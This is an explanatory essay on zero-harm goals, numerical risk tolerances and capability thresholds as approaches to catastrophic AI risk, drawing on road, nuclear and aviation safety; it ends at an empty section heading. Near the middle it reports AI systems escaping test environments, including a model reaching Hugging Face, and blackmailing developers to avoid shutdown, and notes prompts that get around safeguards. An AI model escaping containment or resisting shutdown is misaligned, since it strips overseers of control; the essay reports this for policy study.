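# Zero-harm programs and catastrophic AI risk: should developers and regulators aim for zero, set numerical limits, or both?

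## What zero-harm programs and risk tolerances are

A zero-harm program is a safety program whose declared goal is no deaths, no serious injuries or no injuries at all. Road authorities, builders, mining companies, fire services and hospitals run such programs. The best known is Vision Zero, a policy Sweden's parliament adopted in 1997 with the goal that no one should die or be seriously injured in traffic. A risk tolerance is the amount of risk of a given harm that a company or regulator says it will accept, often stated as a probability per year. An operator whose risk is higher has to reduce it or stop operating. Aviation and nuclear regulators set risk tolerances.

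Zero-harm programs and risk tolerances now matter to the companies that build the most capable AI systems, usually called frontier AI, and to the governments that oversee them. Some of these companies say their products could one day contribute to a catastrophe. They have to decide what to aim for and how much danger to accept along the way.

### The family of zero goals

An early and influential zero program was aimed at quality rather than safety. The Martin Company started Zero Defects in 1962 at its plant in Orlando, Florida, which built the Pershing missile for the US Army. According to *Zero Defects* (2018), a short history by the company's successor, Lockheed Martin, makers of wartime aircraft had tolerated minor defects because mechanics could fix them at the next overhaul, but rockets did not come back for repairs. Lockheed Martin credits the program with a 25 percent cut in the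 missile's rejection rate and a 30 percent cut in scrap costs, though it offers no comparison with plants that had no such program.

Other defense contractors soon took up the method. The US Department of Defense's *A Guide to Zero Defects* (1965) described it as a voluntary appeal to pride in one's work and warned against using it to censure errors. The eventual goal was zero defects, but each shop was to set numerical goals it could reach along the way, such as halving the defect rate of a troublesome assembly, and to post charts of its progress by group, not by name. Workers also filled in forms about anything in their surroundings that led to mistakes, and supervisors had to investigate each report.

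The Japan Industrial Safety and Health Association launched a zero-accident campaign in 1973, borrowing from quality control. The campaign still runs and covers deaths, less serious accidents, occupational illness and accidents on the way to work. In its best-known technique, "pointing and calling," the crew points at each possible hazard before starting a job and either calls out that it is in order or fixes it.

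American builders adopted zero goals later. Their research body, the Construction Industry Institute, began studying zero-accident techniques in 1989 and announced a zero-injury target in 1993. In Australia, an employers' federation and the trade unions agreed on the phrase "zero harm" in 2002, and it became so common that companies now hire "zero harm advisors" where they once hired safety staff. Zero goals had spread to fire safety, suicide prevention, infection control and waste by the time Edvardsson Björnberg, Hansson and colleagues (2023) surveyed the field in *The Vision Zero Handbook*.

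### Three things that "zero" can mean

Arguments about zero-harm programs are often confused because people use "zero" to mean different things. A zero aim is a long-term goal of no deaths or no catastrophes, with no promise about when or whether it will be met. A zero target is a count of zero events in a set period, such as a year without a recorded injury, that is used to judge a manager or a site. People also sometimes take "zero" as a claim that the probability of harm is zero.

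Sweden's road policy shows that an organization can hold the aim while rejecting both the target and the claim. In *Vision Zero*, Tingvall and Haworth (1999) wrote that zero is "not a target to be achieved by a certain date". They assumed that accidents would continue and hoped for at most a "virtually safe" system. Claes Tingvall played a decisive part in creating the policy as Sweden's director of traffic safety.

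The meanings are easier to confuse in workplace programs. In *Vision Zero*, Zwetsloot, Leka and Kines (2017) define the workplace version as the assumption that all accidents, harm and diseases are preventable, and they describe putting it into practice as a process rather than a target. Some Australian employers have gone further and made zero injuries the target for the year, reasoning that a site that can get through one day without an injury can get through 365.

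Even if every accident is preventable, the chance of having none can be well below 100 percent. Suppose a plant has 1,000 independent hazards, and its engineers have cut the yearly chance of an accident from each one to 1 in 10,000. The chance of at least one accident in a year is then 1 − 0.9999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 9.5 percent. The plant would meet a zero-accident target in roughly nine years out of ten, even though its risk was about 9.5 percent in each of those years.

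### What Vision Zero covers, and whom it holds responsible

Vision Zero is narrower than its name suggests. It covers deaths, and injuries from which the victim does not physically recover within a certain time. It largely excludes bruises and dented cars. The Swedish Transport Administration's *This is Vision Zero* says the main problem is that accidents lead to death or lifelong injury, not that they occur. Under this approach, Tingvall and Haworth accept that a safe intersection might have more accidents than a less safe one, as long as none causes lasting harm.

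The method starts from the human body. Injury depends on mechanical force much as the effect of a drug depends on the dose, and below some threshold a crash does no serious damage. Tingvall and Haworth worked back from that threshold to long-term maximum speeds:

| Where cars travel | Possible maximum speed |
|---|---|
| Cars may hit pedestrians | 30 km/h |
| Cars may hit each other from the side | 50 km/h |
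| Cars may meet head-on | 70 km/h |
| Neither side nor head-on impacts can happen | 100 km/h or more |

The figures assume that vehicles have the best available design and everyone wears a seat belt. They also reflect an ethical position. Road planners had long weighed lives against travel time and cost, but under Vision Zero safety limits mobility, so a country that wants faster traffic must first build roads and cars that make crashes at that speed survivable.

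Responsibility also shifts to the system's designers, including road engineers, authorities and carmakers, who always bear ultimate responsibility for its safety. Road users must follow the rules the designers set, but designers should expect drivers to make mistakes. If road users fail to follow the rules through ignorance, unwillingness or inability, the designers must take further steps to prevent deaths and serious injuries.

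Many workplace programs differ on both points. They count every injury that needs more than first aid, usually as a recordable injury rate: the number of such injuries per 200,000 hours worked, which is about what 100 full-time employees work in a year. And they look for the cause in what a worker did. A chief executive of Bechtel, a large American construction company, defended its zero-accident goal on the ground that accidents occur primarily because of someone's unsafe behavior. (Bechtel also allowed any employee to stop work that looked unsafe, so this was not only a matter of blame.)

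But what to count and whom to hold responsible are separate choices, and companies combine them in different ways, so you can tell little from a program's label about what the company does. Shell's "Lifesaving Rules", in force since 2008, focus on activities that can kill, which is close to the Swedish focus, but they depend on workers' obedience, and workers can lose their jobs for breaking one. New Zealand Aluminium Smelters adopted the slogan "Our Goal is Zero" in 1990 and pursued a goal of no accidents of any kind largely by automating hazardous jobs and redesigning the workplace.

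### Risk tolerances and capability thresholds

Safety engineers treat risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. A numerical risk tolerance sets a maximum probability, per year or per system, for harm of a given severity. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give examples from two industries. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million; between the two, operators must reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable. To apply a tolerance, the operator estimates the risk, compares it with the limit and, if the estimate is too high, adds safeguards and estimates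 again.

In AI, catastrophic harm means mass death or many billions in damage from one event or chain of events, up to human extinction. California has its own legal definition. The routes to such harm that most worry researchers include attacks on critical infrastructure, help with biological weapons, and AI systems that escape human control. A tolerance for infrastructure attacks might be that a new model must not raise the likelihood of a given amount of damage from cybercrime by more than a set number of percentage points. Such a limit caps marginal risk, which is the risk a system adds compared with a chosen baseline, but doesn't cap total risk.

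Few AI developers have set numbers like these. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that the field relies mostly on capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability that trigger extra safeguards and stand in for levels of risk. For instance, if tests show that a model gives novices real help toward a biological weapon, a developer might decide not to release it until the company has tightened its security and misuse filters. Developers publish such rules in frontier safety frameworks, their policies for managing severe risks from their most capable models.

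Capability thresholds are attractive because evaluators can test what a model can do far more easily than they can estimate how likely it is to contribute to a disaster. That likelihood also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, whether they can access it, and how well society has prepared. Ziosi and colleagues object that capability thresholds mostly capture whether a harm is possible and often leave out these other factors.

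A developer that sets capability thresholds has accepted some risk, even if nobody has calculated how much. For this reason, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) treats each threshold as an implicit risk tolerance. One threshold it examines is reached when a model helps enough with major cyberattacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". The developer does not define "severe", so an outsider cannot convert the threshold into a probability or a number of victims.

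### Harm that happens every day and harm that has never happened

Road authorities can learn from frequent failures. Edvardsson Björnberg and colleagues report that about 1.3 million people die in crashes around the world every year and some 50 million are injured. An authority can rebuild a junction, wait a few years to see whether fewer people die there, and try another change if the first does not work. One of the ethical rules behind Vision Zero is that every death or serious injury must lead to steps to prevent a similar event, which presupposes that there will be later chances to apply what was learned.

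People have learned from rarer disasters in the same way, but with more harm for each lesson. The United States introduced safety procedures for federally owned dams in 1978, after several major failures in that decade, including the collapse of the Teton Dam in 1976. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, uses this case to explain that advanced AI has so little regulation because the disasters that usually prompt regulation have not happened. Designers of nuclear and chemical plants have partly solved this problem. They cannot wait for enough large accidents to study, so they calculate the chance of one from the faults and near misses of individual parts, which are common enough to count.

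A catastrophe caused by AI may have no precedent, and its size is unknown. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, stresses the unknown size in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. Developers of frontier AI cannot make a reasonable estimate of the worst that could happen, unlike the builders of a bridge, which might collapse and kill people but will not kill a billion.

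Nor can anyone count on a second attempt after extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI systems. Other catastrophes would allow one. An AI-assisted attack that killed tens of thousands would leave survivors, investigators and, presumably, new laws. The Martin Company's engineers had one chance with each rocket, but they could correct their mistakes on the next one.

A capability threshold resembles a speed limit, since both use a measurable quantity as a proxy for danger. But the link between speed and injury is one of the best-known relationships in road safety, and Swedish planners could use it to explain why the limit near pedestrians should be 30 km/h rather than 50. Nobody has a comparable curve relating an AI model's capabilities to the probability of mass death.

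### The question and four answers

AI developers and regulators therefore face a harm that nobody can rule out and hardly anybody would call acceptable. Should they aim for zero catastrophes, state how much risk they will tolerate, rely on capability thresholds and judgment, or combine these?

People can aim for zero catastrophes without believing that the probability can ever be zero. They need only believe that efforts to reduce the number of catastrophes should not stop at any number above zero. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, comes close to this position. It proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous advances in AI until development can go ahead without catastrophic risks, including human extinction, while leaving current, safe applications in use.

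Advocates of a numerical tolerance want AI held to limits like those that already apply to aircraft makers and nuclear operators. CFG uses this comparison to call for strict risk thresholds, and Koessler and colleagues add that regulators, not companies, are the most legitimate bodies to set them.

Developers have mostly chosen capability thresholds. The argument for them is that estimates of catastrophic risk are still too unreliable to govern decisions, so a company should test its models for dangerous abilities and let informed people judge whether its safeguards are good enough.

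The third option is to do both, with zero as the long-term aim and numerical limits on what a developer may do in the meantime. The Department of Defense combined the two in 1965, when it told contractors to treat attainable goals as steps toward an ultimate goal of zero. Koessler and colleagues propose a different combination, in which companies would first define a risk tolerance, use it to help set capability thresholds, and then base decisions mainly on those thresholds until risk estimates improve.

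## The case for making zero catastrophes the aim

The case for a zero aim starts from a moral claim about what people may accept, and doesn't depend on a forecast that zero is achievable. The best-known version comes from road safety. Tingvall and Haworth wrote that it can "never be ethically acceptable" for people to die or be seriously injured while using the road system. Planners know roughly how many deaths a road network will cause in a year, and they can change the network. On this view, if they adopt a goal of 200 deaths, they have given permission for 200 people to die. Tingvall and Haworth include a more general principle in their ethical rules for road designers: "Life and health can never be exchanged for other benefits within the society."

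Supporters also appeal to consistency. Trafikverket, the Swedish Transport Administration, argues that people already take it for granted that nobody should die in a rail, shipping, aviation or workplace accident. An airline that announced an acceptable number of crashes for the coming year would lose its passengers, even though its regulator has a figure for how often critical systems may fail.

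The Norwegian researcher Beate Elvebakk has objected that society accepts deaths among skiers and swimmers because they chose a risky activity, and that driving is similar. But most people who die on the roads were trying to get somewhere and never wanted to take a risk. Even bungee jumpers, who want a thrill, would choose a safer cord if the jump were otherwise the same. The objection is even weaker for AI, because a catastrophe could kill people who had never used an AI system.

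Elvebakk has another objection that is harder to answer. Trying to minimize deaths and trying to eliminate them may be the same in practice, since either way people can only do their best. Sweden adopted an interim target of no more than 220 road deaths in 2020. So the moral argument has to be that a number above zero is wrong as a final goal, even if it can be acceptable as an interim target.

### How a target above zero can sound like permission

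American builders based their argument for zero on how workers interpret a target. In 1996, Emmit J. Nelson, who chaired the Construction Industry Institute's original task force on zero accidents, described a hypothetical firm with 100 employees that had five injuries in a year serious enough to keep people off work. If the owner sets a goal of only two for the next year, Nelson argued, all 100 employees will think the goal allows them an injury, because any of them could be one of the two. Only a goal of zero makes it clear to every employee that their own injury is unacceptable.

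This is doubtful as psychology, because people have strong reasons to protect their fingers whatever target the owner sets. The example is more convincing when applied to a manager, who might put off repairing a guardrail while the site is still within its allowance.

Companies may also misread a shared allowance. Suppose governments decided that AI development as a whole could run a 1 percent risk of catastrophe, and ten developers each took that as the limit on their own work. If the risks were independent, the total risk would be about 9.6 percent, and every company would believe it had complied. But regulators could prevent this by dividing the allowance, giving each developer about 0.1 percent. Nelson's example shows that people can misread a shared allowance, but it doesn't show that every allowance is wrong.

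### Goals that nobody can reach

The most common complaint about Vision Zero is that zero is impossible, so aiming for it is irrational. In *Utopian Goals*, Edvardsson Björnberg (2008) sets out the reasoning that goals exist to help people choose means, and that an unachievable goal cannot do this. When the Swedish government consulted on the policy in the late 1990s, Jämtland county council and Täby municipality both called it unrealistic. Some years later, researchers interviewed 20 local politicians responsible for road safety, and most thought Vision Zero was important but unrealistic. A few saw no point in a vision that nobody could achieve, while others thought zero was still the only morally acceptable goal.

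In *Vision Zero – Is it irrational?*, Rosencrantz, Edvardsson and Hansson (2007) reply that a goal can be rational if people can get closer to it, even if they never fully reach it. Political movements have fought for freedom and justice without expecting to secure them once and for all, and it would be odd to tell them to choose an easier goal. Similarly, an abolitionist who expected some slavery to persist would still not have named an acceptable number of slaves.

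Vision Zero passes this test because anyone can count road deaths, which in Sweden fell from 541 in 1997 to just over 220 in 2019. Some AI catastrophes could also be counted, at least in principle, since one attack that kills 10,000 people is better than two. But extinction can happen only once, so the count would stay at zero until it happened, and progress could only mean lowering its probability.

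Lowering the probability of a catastrophe is still progress. If the risk of extinction is 1 in 100 per year, humanity has about a 37 percent chance of surviving a century. If the risk is 1 in 1,000 per year, the chance is about 90 percent. So zero remains approachable in the sense that Rosencrantz and colleagues require.

The ability to see whether anyone is getting closer to the goal doesn't carry over. Edvardsson and Hansson had earlier proposed that a good goal should also be open to evaluation, so that people can compare their results with it and change course. People would learn very little from ten years without extinction, because the chance of such a decade is about 90 percent at the higher of those two risks and 99 percent at the lower one. If extinction did occur, nobody would be left to record it. People who aim for zero extinction risk therefore have to judge their progress by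 estimates and arguments, and they could be moving away from the goal without noticing. That is a serious weakness, though a numerical limit on extinction risk has it too.

### What campaigners in AI ask for

Hardly anyone in AI policy demands that the probability of catastrophe be exactly zero, but several campaigns use language that comes close. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, released a statement on superintelligence, which it defines as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Hardin (2026) gives the full text in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. The signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports going ahead. More than 50,000 people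 had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

Neither condition specifies a probability. Scientists could agree that a project was safe while putting the risk at one in a million. The demand for public support is about consent, which the public could refuse to a safe system or give to a dangerous one. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, complains that the developers have never asked humanity whether it consents to their work. In the institute's own poll of Americans, 64 percent thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

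The signatories differ over what they signed. One described it in Asia Times as an unequivocal call for a global ban. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who favors a numerical limit on extinction risk, told the institute that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio came nearest to a literal zero. He wants scientists to work out how to design AI systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", a standard that no car or medicine meets.

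Calls for "red lines" sound more absolute. Two nonprofits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* in September 2025. They defined red lines as prohibitions on uses or behaviors of AI that are too dangerous to permit "under any circumstances", and urged governments to agree on some by the end of 2026. The campaign does not endorse any particular line, but its examples include letting AI systems decide to launch nuclear weapons and developing systems that people could not immediately shut down after losing control of them. Some of the examples include exceptions. One would prohibit systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves "without explicit human authorization", so a government or company could presumably authorize them to do so.

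Governments look unlikely to meet the deadline. In late November 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, was still asking countries to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

Even with an absolute prohibition, someone has to decide whether a given system complies. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a companion essay on an OECD website, proposes that policymakers and experts define each red line precisely enough to test. Developers would then have to show in advance, with high confidence, that their systems will not cross it, and those who could not would have to redesign them. The model is nuclear power, where operators must prove "extraordinarily low failure probabilities", which are still above zero, before they start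 a plant.

The essay concludes that developers of today's language models probably could not meet this standard. Nobody can reliably trace why a model produces a particular output, and people keep finding prompts that get around the safeguards, so a low error rate on ordinary inputs is little proof that a model is safe. The essay also argues that regulators should not relax the standard to suit what developers can manage, because the right level of safety depends on what humanity needs to protect itself.

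Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, used stronger words in September 2026, when he called for "cast-iron guarantees" around the safety and security of AI (Euronews, *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose existential risk to humanity*, 2026). His specific requests were more modest: agreed red lines, independent verification and closer cooperation on security within the industry. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, quotes Türk's view that AI is "too powerful" if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails developers to avoid being turned off. Some AI has already failed that test, since Stanciuc notes that OpenAI confirmed in July that one of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Observed behavior is easier to check than a probability, but an escape can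 be observed only after it has happened.

### Safety that has to last forever

All these proposals, like the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, leave a way for development to resume. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, doubts that there is one. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and warns that people would get only one chance to bring it under control. He concludes that nobody can fully control advanced AI. He grants that some kinds of control may be possible in certain situations, but thinks partial control is probably not enough in most of them. If he is right, requiring proof of safety before building amounts to a permanent ban.

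Yampolskiy compares keeping AI safe to building a perpetual motion machine, a comparison that also comes up in a podcast interview, The Great Simplification's *Ep 233*. The point is that safeguards that work on this year's model are not enough, because safety would have to hold for every later system and through every change a system makes to itself.

Part of the case for zero is arithmetic. A constant extinction risk of 1 in 1,000 per year leaves fairly good odds of surviving a century, but it adds up to about 63 percent over a thousand years. Over a long enough time, any fixed yearly risk above zero approaches certainty. If the risk instead started at 1 in 1,000 and halved every decade, the total would never exceed about 2 percent, however long the future lasted. This is a reason to keep aiming at zero that doesn't apply to road safety, since a country could accept 200 road deaths a year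 and carry on indefinitely.

The same arithmetic counts against Yampolskiy's pessimism. If the risk of catastrophe keeps falling fast enough, safety can last even though the risk never reaches zero. To rule this out, Yampolskiy would have to show that the risk cannot fall that fast, and the impossibility of full control doesn't establish this by itself.

### Whether a zero aim forbids everything

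Taken literally, a demand for zero probability of catastrophe is impossible to obey, because every option carries some risk. Releasing a new model could lead to catastrophe, but so could pausing, since a less careful developer might reach the same capabilities first, or a pandemic might spread that AI could have helped to stop. The demand therefore rules out every option and doesn't help people choose between them. They could instead choose the option with the lowest probability of catastrophe, but then they would have to give up any benefit, however large, for the tiniest reduction in risk.

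Prohibitions and red lines mostly avoid this problem because they forbid acts. A company can comply completely with a ban on building superintelligence by not building it. Supporters of the ban still have to argue that it makes the world safer, which requires comparing the risks with and without it.

Defenders of Vision Zero also reply that the policy doesn't put safety before everything else. If it did, Sweden would have had to close its roads in 1997 and reopen only those where nobody could die, but it kept them open. Tingvall also left some room for cost, writing in 1997 that planners must always take an opportunity to save lives unless a more cost-effective measure would bring the same benefit.

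Vision Zero changed the order in which people set goals and make compromises. With unemployment, governments compromise first. They work out how low it can go without damaging their other economic goals, and make that figure the target. With manslaughter, they set the goal first. Every killing counts as a failure, and the police aren't asked to find an economically optimal number, although no force has unlimited money for prevention. Under Vision Zero, every road death also counts as a failure, and any trade-off between safety and cost is a temporary concession that planners should replace as soon as they can.

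On this reading, a zero aim for AI defines what counts as failure but doesn't determine what developers may do today. A company that ran a small risk of catastrophe would be making a compromise, which it would have to revisit whenever a safer method appeared. This also partly answers Elvebakk. Two companies doing their best will act alike whatever their targets, but a company with a target above zero has an excuse to stop reducing risk once it reaches that target.

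The drawback of aiming for zero catastrophes is that it gives very little help with particular decisions. A developer can't use the aim to decide whether to release a model with an estimated 1 in 10,000 chance of contributing to mass death, and needs something else, such as an interim limit. A promise to do better later made Sweden's concessions easier to accept, but such a promise can't justify a concession on extinction risk, because there might be no later chance.

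## The case for a numerical risk tolerance

A developer deciding whether to release a model has to know how much risk is too much. Advocates of a numerical tolerance want that limit set in advance, because safeguards are hard to judge without it. If a company tightens its misuse filters after a worrying test but has never said how much risk it will accept, an outsider can't tell whether it has tightened them enough.

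### From a tolerance to a decision

Koessler and colleagues consider a risk tolerance more principled than a capability threshold, because it refers directly to the harm people want to prevent. For now, though, they would use it mainly to help set capability thresholds.

Here is how that could work, using invented numbers. Suppose a government will accept a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that terrorists use AI to kill more than 1,000 people with a biological weapon. Experts think 20 groups a year would try, and that the developer's safeguards would keep 18 of them from getting any help. To stay within the limit, each of the other two could have at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of success. The developer asks the experts which test results would show that a model gives a group that high a chance, and those results become the capability threshold.

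In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) write that once a developer fixes any two of the tolerance, the model's capabilities and the strength of the safeguards, the third follows. In the example, if the safeguards stopped only 10 of the 20 groups, each of the others could have at most a 1 in 100,000 chance, so the developer would have to lower the capability threshold. If a developer can't make its safeguards strong enough, Campos and colleagues say it should pause development.

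They suggest two ways to state the tolerance. They prefer to combine probability and severity per unit of time, such as less than a given chance per year of a given amount of economic damage. Where severity is hard to measure, a developer can describe a scenario in words and limit its probability. Their example is "no more than 10% chance per year" that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The figure is only an illustration, but a developer that ran a 10% risk every year for ten years would have about a 65% chance of contributing to such an attack. Writing the limit down at least lets people object that it is too high.

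Campos and colleagues give another example, which they call fictional, that links a tolerance to a test. If a model solves 60 percent of the tasks in Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, the developer must protect it at a specified level of security to keep the chance of $500 million in damage below 1 percent per year. They admit that nobody can establish such a link with current methods. They think regulators should set the tolerance through a democratic process and that, until then, developers should publish their own tolerances and justify any large departure from what other industries accept.

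### Why larger accidents get stricter limits

The simplest way to compare risks is to multiply probability by severity:

R = P × S

A 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 1,000 people comes to 0.1 expected deaths per year, as does a 1 in 100 million chance per year of an accident that kills 10 million. If an accident could have several outcomes, analysts multiply the probability of each one by its deaths and add the results. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI risk, defines the risk as expected harm over a stated period. On this definition, a model's risk depends on the conditions in which people use it. A model could be within the limit while it runs on a company's servers behind filters, and exceed the limit once anyone can download it.

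If a regulator limited only expected damage, meaning probability multiplied by damage, to $5 million per year, a developer could run a 1 percent annual chance of causing $500 million in damage or a 1 in a million annual chance of causing $5 trillion. Many regulators want to be stricter about the larger disaster than such a limit would be. A very large accident can overwhelm the hospitals and emergency services that limit the harm from a smaller one, and it can leave nobody able to compensate the victims. *COMAH Safety Reports*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) for sites with major chemical hazards, quotes a principle that decisions about safety spending should reflect the possibility of "large numbers of people being killed in one go".

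Regulators can express this with a frequency-number curve. It shows, for each number of deaths N, the yearly frequency F(N) of accidents that kill at least N people. A common form of limit is

F(N) ≤ C / N<sup>a</sup>

where C sets how strict the limit is overall and a sets how quickly it tightens as accidents get larger. If a is 1, an accident ten times as deadly must be ten times as rare, which keeps expected deaths about the same. If a is 2, it must be a hundred times as rare. Dutch guidelines for hazardous plants have used an exponent of 2, with a limit of 1 in 100,000 per year for accidents that kill 10 or more people and 1 in 10 million for accidents that kill 100 or more.

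HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) gives a single point rather than a full curve. It treats the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 per year. The table below uses each exponent to extend that point to larger accidents. The first row is HSE's criterion, and the other rows are illustrative.

| People killed in one accident | Maximum yearly frequency if a = 1 | Maximum yearly frequency if a = 2 |
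|---|---|---|
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 500 or more | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 5,000 or more | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 50 million |
| 50,000 or more | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 5 billion |

The choice of exponent hardly matters for a factory explosion, but for the accidents that worry AI researchers it can change the limit a thousandfold or more. Existing practice doesn't settle which exponent to use, since the limits that Koessler and colleagues report for accidents with 1,000 deaths range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year. Enforcement varies too. According to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, when the only objection to a risk was the number of people who might die at once, British policy was to ask companies to take affordable measures voluntarily rather than force them to reduce the risk. So a government that wanted to borrow a figure for AI would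 have to choose among many and defend its choice.

### A limit for extinction

Stuart Russell has suggested a numerical limit for the risk of human extinction from AI. In late 2025 he told Damian Whitworth of The Times that if people accept a 1 in 10 million chance per year of a nuclear meltdown, an acceptable chance of extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. He concluded that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow" (Whitworth, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*). Russell would require developers to show that a system's risk is below the limit before deploying it.

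Checking Russell's conclusion requires a yearly estimate of the danger, and most published estimates aren't yearly. The interview mentions estimates of 25 percent from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, 20 percent from Elon Musk and 10 percent from Sundar Pichai of Google, but gives no time period for any of them. If a 10 percent risk is spread evenly over a century, it is about 0.1 percent per year. That is 100,000 times Russell's looser limit and a million times his stricter one, which matches the multiples he gave.

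Some people expect the danger sooner. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally puts the chance at more than 10 percent within a decade, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter in September 2026, though he considers current models low-risk. If the yearly risk is constant, a 10 percent chance over ten years means a yearly chance of 1 − 0.9<sup>1/10</sup>, or about 1 percent. That is roughly a million times Russell's looser limit and ten million times the stricter one. Hubinger's forecast covers systems that people may build over the decade, so it doesn't show that any current model exceeds either limit by that much.

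Russell's argument starts from an uncertain figure for the risk of a nuclear meltdown. Koch, in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, reports him using 1 in a million per year, ten times the figure in the interview. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's goal for existing reactors is looser than either, at 1 in 10,000 per year for serious damage to a reactor's core. If Russell had started from that goal and kept the same proportions, his limit for extinction would have been between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million.

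But his conclusion would still hold. A yearly risk of 1 percent would be at least 1,000 times too high. Even if forecasters such as Hubinger have overestimated the risk a hundredfold, it would be ten times the loosest of these limits. People can therefore be very unsure of the risk and still be confident that it exceeds the limits.

Russell's figure of a 1 in 100 million chance per year of killing everyone is lenient by some standards. With about 8 billion people alive, it comes to 80 expected deaths per year, not counting people who would have been born later. Extending HSE's criterion for accidents with 50 deaths to 8 billion deaths, with an exponent of 1, gives a limit of 1 in 800 billion per year. HSE wrote the criterion for industrial sites, not for extinction, but the comparison shows that a figure like Russell's doesn't require unusual caution about large accidents.

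Developers can't yet verify that they have met the limit. No series of tests could demonstrate a risk as low as 1 in 100 million per year for a new kind of system. A developer would need an argument based on how the system works, and nobody can yet give one for a large language model. For now, a government that enforced Russell's limit would in practice prohibit any system that could plausibly cause extinction.

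### How well numerical estimates have done

The best-known warning about safety numbers comes from spaceflight. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the breakup of the Space Shuttle Challenger in 1986. In an appendix to its report, he wrote that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. He pointed out that if the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

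The engineers' estimate was much closer. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. The chance of two or more losses in that many flights would have been about 1 in a million if the managers had been right, and about 39 percent if the engineers had been.

The two groups had different kinds of evidence. A range safety officer had looked up nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets and found that 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Allowing for early mistakes and better inspection, he thought a rate a little below 1 in 100 might be possible. The managers had no comparable record behind their figure, and they had a launch schedule to keep. The Shuttle is therefore a reason to distrust a risk estimate from people who need it to be low, but it is a poor argument against estimating, because a rough calculation from past failures gave nearly the right answer.

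Nuclear engineers had to estimate the chance of a core melting from the failure rates of valves, pumps and operators. The US government's 1975 Reactor Safety Study put it at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. In 1978 a review group chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis said it couldn't tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but was confident that the study had greatly understated their uncertainty. A reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979.

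The world's nuclear power plants have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. If the average risk of core damage had matched the American goal of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, the expected number of damaged cores would be two. The usual count is five: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011. Calculations that treat failures as independent can miss shared causes, such as the tsunami that disabled all three of the Fukushima reactors.

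This record is worse than the goal, but only by a factor of two or three. If we count accidents rather than reactors, it is compatible with the goal, since three or more accidents would occur about a third of the time when two are expected. The comparison is also a little unfair, because the goal was American and two of the three accidents happened abroad. Still, an error of this size would not affect Russell's argument.

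In aviation, the limit of one in a billion per flight-hour came from working backward. Regulators observed about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and attributed about a tenth of these to failures of the aircraft's systems. They wanted new designs to do no worse, so all system failures together had to stay below 1 in 10 million. They then assumed that an airliner had about 100 possible failures that could bring it down, and divided the allowance among them:

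10<sup>−6</sup> × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10<sup>−9</sup>

The limit therefore applies to each type of failure rather than to crashes in general. Campos and colleagues convert it into one catastrophic event per 114,155 years of continuous flight. No manufacturer can test an aircraft for that long, so engineers test the parts and calculate how likely several are to fail together, which is why aircraft have duplicates of almost every important system.

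Airliners have become extremely safe under this regime, though better pilot training, air traffic control and accident investigation also contributed. The Boeing 737 MAX shows that the method can fail when engineers misjudge which failures the limit covers, or when a regulator doesn't act on an alarming estimate. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software acted on false readings from a single sensor. Boeing's safety analysis hadn't classified a malfunction of that software as catastrophic, so the company never had to show that the probability of such a malfunction was below one in a billion. After the first crash, analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

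### Attempts to calculate the risk from AI

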